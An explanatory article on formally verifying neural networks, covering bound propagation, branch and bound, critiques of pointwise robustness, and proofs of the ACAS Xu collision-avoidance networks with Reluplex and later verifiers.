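# Formal verification of machine-learning behaviour beyond pointwise robustness, and the maturity of formal methods for autonomous systems

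## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it satisfies a stated property for every input the property covers. The idea comes from ordinary software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right result. Aircraft makers now check flight software with formal tools, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that a revision in the 2010s opened the certification standard for such software to these methods. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first method for verifying neural networks to 2001, for very small networks, and the first methods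 for non-trivial ones to about 2017.

Much of the work since then concerns pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to one known input do not change the network's decision. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) collects the notes of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles. In the note on formal verification, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan wrote that researchers had concentrated on pointwise robustness because it was the only available specification made for machine learning. They asked what such proofs contribute to the claim that matters for a vehicle, that its required behaviour is well defined and that it behaves that way on the road.

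### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture and the output a score for each label, with the highest score deciding the label. The network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights and biases are then fixed, so the trained network is a long but exact formula.

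A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and within each region every ReLU stays either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input), so the network is a linear function there. Many verification methods use this structure.

Someone can know a network's formula without understanding what it computes. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks with the same layout of two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, and its function is much less clear. Given 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, given 4 and 9 it outputs 9.026, and given 4 and 93 it outputs 92.79. Someone who tested only these pairs might well conclude that it also computes the larger input, with a small error.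 But given −5 and −3, all three ReLUs output zero, so the network outputs only its bias, 0.07, although the larger input is −3.

### Specifications and counterexamples

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof covers all the inputs, including the infinitely many that nobody tried, but someone must first state exactly what is to be proved.

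The statement to be proved about a network is its specification. It usually has two parts, a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition). The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the precondition yields an output that meets the postcondition. Albarghouthi gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the precondition that the input is at most 0.1 and the postcondition that the output is at most 1. The function does not satisfy this specification, because an input of 0.1 gives 1.1. An input like this, which meets the precondition but not the postcondition, is called a counterexample, and a single one is enough to show that the specification does not hold.

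Specifications for neural networks normally leave out the hidden units, because even the designer can seldom say what value one should take. For many tasks, the correct outputs are just as hard to specify. Nobody can define mathematically when a grid of pixels shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that with such a definition we would probably not need the network. People can write partial requirements, which state things the network should always or never do. Albarghouthi is among those who consider choosing these requirements harder than proving that a network meets them.

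### A small network, worked in full

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The specification is that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 2. For a network this small, a reader can check the claim by hand. The second ReLU is off from 0 to 1, so f(x) = x. Both ReLUs are on from 1 to 2, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true outputs therefore run from 0 to 1. A network with thousands of ReLUs can have too many regions to check one by one, so a verifier needs a procedure that takes less computation.

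Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's output. It replaces the input with a range and carries that range through each operation in turn. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and x lies between 0 and 2, then ReLU(x) also lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Researchers call this layer-by-layer calculation bound propagation, and interval arithmetic is its fastest and least precise form.

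The range from −1 to 2 is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. An output of −1 would require the first ReLU to give 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second to give 1, which happens only at x = 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for both ReLUs receiving the same x. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) illustrates this dependency problem with a toy network that computes a steering angle from the distance and approach angle of an intruder. The steering angle must not exceed 20. Its true range is 6 to 16, but interval arithmetic gives 0 to 22, which is too loose to prove that the limit holds.

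An over-approximation may include values that the function never outputs, but it includes every value that the function does output. If every value in the computed range meets the postcondition, so does every actual output, so the range above proves that f(x) never exceeds 2. It does not prove that f(x) ≥ 0, because it includes negative numbers. But −1 is not a counterexample, because no input produces it, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

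A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound and incomplete. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method, though they caution that complete network verifiers are typically sound only for exact real numbers and not for a computer's rounded arithmetic. Completeness is impossible for ordinary programs in general, since no automatic tool can decide correctness for all of them. For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any ReLU-network property built from linear inequalities and the usual logical operators, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

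### Splitting the problem

The bounds on f improve if the verifier splits the inputs at x = 1 and repeats the same arithmetic on each half.

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The output cannot be negative on either half, and the two halves cover the whole input range, so f(x) ≥ 0 for every input. The upper bound of 2 on the second half is still too high, but this property does not depend on it.

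The general form of this procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier starts with a list containing one case, the whole input region. It takes a case from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property there, it discards the case; if they show a violation, it stops and returns a counterexample; if they do neither, it splits the case and adds the parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds throughout the input region. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this combination of splitting and bound propagation as the pattern behind most modern verifiers.

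Splitting does not always lead to an answer. The same network also satisfies f(x) ≤ 1, but on any slice of inputs between 1 and 2 with width w, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + w. With 128 equal slices that is enough to prove f(x) ≤ 1.01, but no finite number of slices proves f(x) ≤ 1. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the inputs as a complete method, but this example shows that a proof is guaranteed only if the property holds with some margin. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that earlier work usually assumed that branch and bound was complete, although completeness can fail even when the verifier considers every possible case.

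Better bounds help more than extra slices here. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, so that the ReLU may be on or off. Two straight lines then enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this linear relaxation, which the leading verifiers rely on. In the example, z is x − 1, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is x/2. Since ReLU(x) = x on this range, f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This proves the original property without splitting. The lower line with α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, the bound that slicing could not reach. These bounds are tighter because x stays in the formulas and can cancel. With α = 0 the same calculation gives only f(x) ≤ x, and so at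 most 2, which is why some tools search for good values of α automatically.

In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs accumulate, so the verifier still has to split the problem into cases. It can split the inputs, as above, but halving every pixel of a 784-pixel image once would create 2^784 cases, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. The verifier can instead split an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. For f, this is the same split at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and an exact answer is easy to compute, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

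Solver-based methods such as Reluplex write the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints (here 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) < 0) and search for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and the property is proved if the solver shows that no solution exists.

### Pointwise robustness

Pointwise robustness, which many authors call local robustness, fits the same mould. It needs a classifier c, a known input x₀, a distance measure and a radius ε. The usual distance is L∞, written ‖x − x₀‖∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image this means that every pixel may change at once, but none by more than ε. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the classifier as robust at x₀ with radius ε if

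c(x) = c(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

They also define the threshold radius at which this begins to fail, which is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with a different label. In their image experiments they set ε to 20, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Other distances are possible, such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up all the changes instead of taking the largest.

The network f can serve as a classifier that labels an input x "high" when f(x) ≥ 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The label changes at x = 0.5. At x₀ = 0.8, the classifier is robust for every radius up to 0.3 but no larger. At x₀ = 0.5, on the boundary, it is not robust for any positive radius. A proof of robustness at 0.8 with radius 0.2 covers only the inputs from 0.6 to 1.0.

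In this specification, the precondition is that the input lies in the box around x₀, and the postcondition is that the original label keeps the highest score. Writing it doesn't require a definition of "dog", and the same template works for any classifier, which largely explains its popularity. However, Khlaaf and Ryan could not see which safety claim it would support.

### Broader properties

Other specifications cover larger regions of input, compare several runs of a network, or take in the machine that the network controls. The main kinds are these:

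- A functional specification states what the output must be over a whole region of inputs. If another aircraft approaches from the left, a collision-avoidance network advises a right turn.
- Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output. A higher income, with everything else equal, never reduces an applicant's credit score.
- Individual fairness requires equal treatment of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Two loan applicants who differ only in gender receive the same decision.
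- Global robustness extends the comparison of nearby inputs beyond known samples. Any two sensor readings within a set distance of each other, anywhere in the permitted range, lead to nearly the same steering command.
- Semantic properties of images and language concern changes that preserve meaning. A film review still counts as positive after "enjoyable" replaces "delightful".
- A bound on failure probability allows some failures but limits how often they occur. For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the output is unsafe less than once in a million cases.
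- Closed-loop safety concerns a controller together with the thing it controls, where each output changes the next input. A robot that starts anywhere in a marked area never drives into a wall.

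## Why pointwise robustness says little about safety

In the TIGARS notes, Khlaaf and Ryan argued that proofs of pointwise robustness do little to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe. They started from seven attributes that engineers assess in safety-related components: functionality, performance, reliability, operability, robustness, availability and security. A proof about a network is useful if it supports a claim about these attributes. Their case against pointwise robustness, in the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, has five premises:

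- It is hard to define a meaningful neighbourhood, meaning a set of inputs around a known one that should all receive the same decision.
- The neighbourhoods that researchers use are arbitrary and conservative.
- Nobody can predict all future inputs, so nobody can list all the points where the network should be robust.
- Mathematical distance between images is a poor proxy for the difference that people see.
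- The property assumes an unrealistic attacker, who must make changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply cover it.

Khlaaf and Ryan concluded that research into such properties is "not a priority for real time critical systems". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) repeated the conclusion for a wider audience in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, writing that the specification and the techniques for proving it "fall short of justifying functionality, dependability, and security claims". Khlaaf was one of that report's 59 authors, so it does not independently confirm the argument. Two of the premises, that the neighbourhoods are arbitrary and that nobody can list all future inputs, are older than TIGARS. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) had stated both in nearly the same words in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*.

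### Choosing a neighbourhood

Researchers usually choose a small radius because, as Goodfellow and Papernot explained, people agree that all the images in a small enough neighbourhood belong to the same class. The full set of images in that class is presumably much larger and has an irregular shape that is hard to specify. A larger radius captures more of this set but may also include images of something else.

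The one-input classifier from the previous section, which labels an input "high" from 0.5 upwards, illustrates the problem. Suppose the correct label also changes at 0.5. Any classifier that labels 0.8 "high" and is robust there with a radius of 0.4 must also label 0.45 "high", which is wrong. A valid proof of its robustness would therefore prove that it makes this mistake.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced this failure in a real network using MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Earlier researchers had proved that the network gave the correct label to 87% of the test images and kept it for every change within a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that radius to make people see a different digit.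 They made some alterations by hand and others with a program that searched for the closest image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 37% of images and the manual method on 88%. Because the network kept the old label, as the proof guaranteed, its labels matched people's on 60% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones.

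They also proved that no easy choice of distance avoids the problem. Under an ideal distance, every image would be closer to all images that share its true label than to any image with a different label. Such a distance would make it possible to label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Constructing it is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, which the network only approximates.

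This supports the first premise for images, but the premise is weaker when the inputs are physical measurements. If a speedometer is accurate to within 1 km/h, that error is a meaningful radius.

The usual distance measures also match human vision poorly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people barely notice when an image moves sideways by one pixel, but these measures usually count it as a large change. Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, by replacing the bird with a pineapple and by adding random noise. The two altered images are equally far from the original, even though only the first changes what the photograph shows.

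A proof of robustness under one distance measure may also guarantee little under another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive the conversion between them. For a 784-pixel image, a guarantee out to a straight-line distance of 2 covers changes to all pixels at once only up to 2/√784, or about 0.07 per pixel. They add that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart genuine images lie. The images in a collection might all be within that distance of one another, or none might be.

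### Whether reported violations matter

If distance is a poor guide to what people see, some of the counterexamples verifiers report should be harmless. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how many are. It counts a counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label. In one example, the verifier altered a 0 and the network called it a 6, which is what the altered image looks like.

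Experts could not inspect thousands of images, so the researchers used a committee of other networks to classify them. The committee had nine networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A label was acceptable if about 30% of the committee assigned it. The researchers then checked the committee's results by eye for one network per dataset, at a radius of 0.03.

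| Collection | Counterexamples | False positives by committee | False positives after manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for the manual MNIST figure, but its counts give 11.4%. The researchers also tried a looser property, which lets the network choose any label that the committee accepts for the original image. With this property, false positives on the MNIST network fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307.

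About nine in ten of the violations on these two networks were therefore real mistakes. The distance objection is not a reason to dismiss most counterexamples at a small radius, at least for networks that make many plain errors.

For a more robust network, a much higher share of successful attacks can be images in which people no longer recognise the correct object. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified a record 73.71% of images correctly under attack, at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network had misclassified. They judged 727 of them (28%) invalid because the correct object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The researchers estimate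 that people would, on average, classify about 90% of the full set of altered images correctly. To score 100% at this radius, a network would have to label some images as objects that people can no longer see in them.

The two studies define a bad counterexample differently, so they do not establish a trend. Still, ambiguous images should make up a larger share of the remaining failures as training removes the clear mistakes. Neither study examined whether a mistake would cause harm in a larger system, which a safety engineer would need to know.

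### Inputs between the test points

Suppose a team proves robustness with a radius of 0.05 at 1,000 MNIST images. Each image has 784 pixels, and each proof covers a box at most 0.1 wide in every pixel. If an image had only one pixel, ten boxes would cover all its possible values. Each additional pixel multiplies the number of boxes needed by ten.

| Pixels | Boxes needed to cover every input | Largest fraction that 1,000 boxes can cover |
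|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 784 | 10^784 | 10^−781 |

Even this assumes that all 1,000 proofs succeed. On one MNIST network at this radius, the verifier that Afzal and colleagues used found proofs for only 96 of 993 images.

The fraction in the last row exaggerates the practical problem, because almost every point in this space is random speckle that no camera would produce. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagrees with the others in one section, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. The practical problem depends on how often errors occur in ordinary use and, for security, also on how easily an attacker can find and repeat one.

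But the boxes miss ordinary images too. A new image falls inside a box only if it matches a test image to within 0.05 at all 784 pixels. A test digit moved sideways by one pixel normally falls outside, because pixels at the edge of a pen stroke change by much more than 0.05.

If the 1,000 test images are a random sample of what the network will receive, the share with robustness proofs is a cautious estimate of how often the network will be robust at a new image. Gilmer and colleagues likewise describe robustness scores as averages over the data, not worst-case guarantees. Like an ordinary test score, the estimate applies only if the inputs on the road resemble the test set.

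### The assumed attacker

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether real attackers are limited to small changes. They examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a fixed radius. They then looked for a real system whose attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop or re-film the picture to evade automatic detection, and their viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

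This argument shows that attackers don't need subtle changes, but not that subtle changes are harmless. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, designed to be less noticeable to people, consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny. A pointwise proof still might not rule out such a sign, because the printed changes may exceed the radius and the car sees the sign from distances and angles that may be missing from the test set.

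Larger changes can fool a network without confusing people. Gilmer and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that had withstood many attempts to fool it within a radius of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested visible geometric masks on photographs. The six human participants averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while several models' accuracy dropped sharply even at the easy level. Some verification research now addresses visible changes, including *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026).

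Many of the defences against small changes that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also increased the error rate on unaltered images. They doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

### The case for checking it anyway

Pointwise robustness may still be necessary for safety, even if it is not sufficient. If an invisible change to an image makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the network has failed its functional requirement. This argument holds only within a radius where the correct label stays the same. Within that radius, such a counterexample is stronger evidence against a network than a proof of robustness is in its favour, because the proof covers only a small region around one input.

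Cullen and colleagues consider a similar reply, that a partial guarantee still makes a model more secure than no guarantee. They accept this but expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, and they call the likely result "security theater". A robustness proof shows that a label does not change, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere. Researchers can check the labels of test images, but the correct labels are unknown for the inputs a deployed system receives, and an image that an attacker has already altered can have its own valid robustness proof.

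Another advantage is that researchers can check robustness without expert knowledge of the task, even where a functional specification is impractical to write, as *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) notes. But somebody still has to choose the radius, and the experiments on MNIST show that this choice depends on what the images mean. Because the property does not describe the task, a proof of it reveals little about driving.

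The best argument for work on pointwise robustness is that it gave developers of verification tools a common problem on which to compare methods. The first system to prove that a network's label stays constant across a neighbourhood dates from 2010, and Goodfellow and Papernot report that its developers demonstrated it on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. Alberti and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, was originally designed for local robustness. It describes a range of inputs and a set of linear conditions on the outputs. Many functional requirements have the same form, so the same verifiers can attempt them. However, VNN-LIB cannot express a property that involves several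 networks.

Research on neural-network verification still focuses on robustness more than its tools require. *FAME* (2026) describes adversarial robustness as the field's most widely studied property. Khlaaf and Ryan had singled out Reluplex as an exception because its developers had also used it to check functional requirements on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision.

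## Proving functional requirements: the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs of functional requirements concern networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The networks are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of a newer collision-avoidance system than TCAS. All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks with a new verifier, when other tools could handle only networks about a tenth of the size.

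### What the networks do

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table, which listed the best action for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware could not hold it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has five inputs:

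- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the drone's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's own heading
- v_own, the drone's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Angles are in radians and increase anticlockwise. A positive θ means the intruder is to the left, and a ψ close to π or −π means it is flying in the opposite direction.

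The choice of network depends on two more quantities: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

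Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested points.

### Requirements as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. These are three of them:

| Property | In words | Condition on the inputs | Condition on the outputs |
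|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | "Strong right" has the lowest score |
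| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |

A safety engineer can use a proof of property 3 more directly than a proof of pointwise robustness, because the former rules out a specific dangerous output in a specific situation. Its input region describes an encounter in the air rather than a box around a test example.

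However, the inequalities cover far fewer situations than the verbal descriptions of the properties suggest. Property 5 covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they are less than a second from meeting, and advice matters most well before then.

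One of the networks is used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and no time is left before vertical separation is lost. More properties apply to it than to most of the other networks, but together they cover less than 0.1% of its input range by volume, if the ranges in property 7 are taken as the full input range. Most of the network's behaviour therefore has no stated requirement, although the share of real encounters covered may differ because encounters are not spread evenly over the range. Proving all ten properties would also not show that following the advice prevents a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move as well.

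### How Reluplex works

Reluplex searches for a counterexample by solving the constraints that describe the network and the negated property. Most of these constraints are linear, with equations for the weighted sums and inequalities for the conditions on inputs and outputs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve the linear constraints. It starts with values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their limits. It then corrects one value at a time and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a value is outside its limit and no other value can be adjusted to correct it, the constraints have no solution.

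The ReLUs are the difficulty, because they are not linear. A solver could consider every combination of "on" and "off", but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex instead gives each ReLU two variables, one for the sum that enters it and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. The search then goes as follows:

1. Use the simplex method to correct any value outside its limits.
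2. If a ReLU's output does not match its input, change one of them to match. This may push other values outside their limits, in which case return to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
4. Stop with a counterexample if all the constraints hold, or with a proof if every case leads to a contradiction.

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows both outcomes. Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and the property is that f(x) stays below 0.5. Reluplex searches for an x in that range where f(x) is at least 0.5.

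| Step | x | First ReLU (input → output) | Second ReLU (input → output) | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 → 0 | −1 → 0 | 0 |
| Raise the network output to 0.5 | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | −1 → 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct the first ReLU's input | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without splitting.

Now suppose the property is that f(x) stays above −0.1. Reluplex looks for an output of −0.1 or less, which it can get by raising the second ReLU's output to 0.1. To match, that ReLU's input must also be 0.1, so x becomes 1.1. The first ReLU's output must then rise to 1.1, and this pushes the network's output back up to 1. Further corrections fail in the same way, so Reluplex splits the second ReLU into two cases:

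- If it is off, the network's output equals the first ReLU's output, which is never negative.
- If it is on, x is at least 1, so the first ReLU must be on too. The network's output is then x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case allows an output of −0.1, which proves the property. In the second case, the new limit on x settled the first ReLU without another split, which is why Reluplex keeps tightening the limits on each variable as it searches. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

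Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers each ran on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the other five, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Here, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

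To show that the problem is hard, the proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

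The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires a total of n. Extra ReLUs force each input to be close to 0 or 1. An input that meets these constraints solves the formula. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

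This worst-case result implies that any verifier will probably fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on a particular network, or that difficulty depends only on size. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with a construction like the one above. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100.

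NP-completeness concerns only the time needed to decide such properties, so it is consistent with Bollig's proof that an algorithm can decide them. A counterexample can always be checked quickly, but when none exists, there is no known way to always provide a proof that can be checked comparably quickly.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 combinations of property and network. It proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The 41 successful proofs of this property took more than four and a half days in total.

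Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, which means the specification was at fault. The other counterexample, for property 8, was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain it.

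VNN-COMP now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, three of the thirteen verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved half.

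The table compares the times for the last six properties. Ladner and colleagues do not label the instances by property, so the 2026 columns are based on the assumption that the instances appear in numerical order, which fits the known verdicts. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time | Vibecheck, 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
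| 5 | Proved | 5.4 hours | Proved | 5.86 seconds |
| 6 | Proved | 50.1 hours | Proved | 8.40 seconds |
| 7 | Ran out of time | – | Counterexample | 1.53 seconds |
| 8 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours | Counterexample | 1.25 seconds |
| 9 | Proved | 27.7 hours | Proved | 4.77 seconds |
| 10 | Proved | 5.5 hours | Proved | 4.57 seconds |

Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, since Vibecheck runs on a graphics processor, but the methods have also changed. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation, and researchers have used it in many other studies. Marabou did not compete in 2026, and the leading tools that year combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

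Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers a network's whole input range, and it is false. The violation would probably cause an unnecessary turn rather than a collision, because this network handles aircraft that will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds.

If the instances are listed in order, 39 of the 47 counterexamples concern property 2, and another six concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. These networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute, so repeating that advice may well be right. So a "violated" result in the competition does not always mean that the network broke a requirement its designers wanted.

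The two sets of results also differ on property 2 for one network, where Reluplex reported a counterexample but the 2026 tools proved that the property holds. Rounding may be the cause, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues warned that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Requirements in other fields

Several other benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 contain functional specifications.

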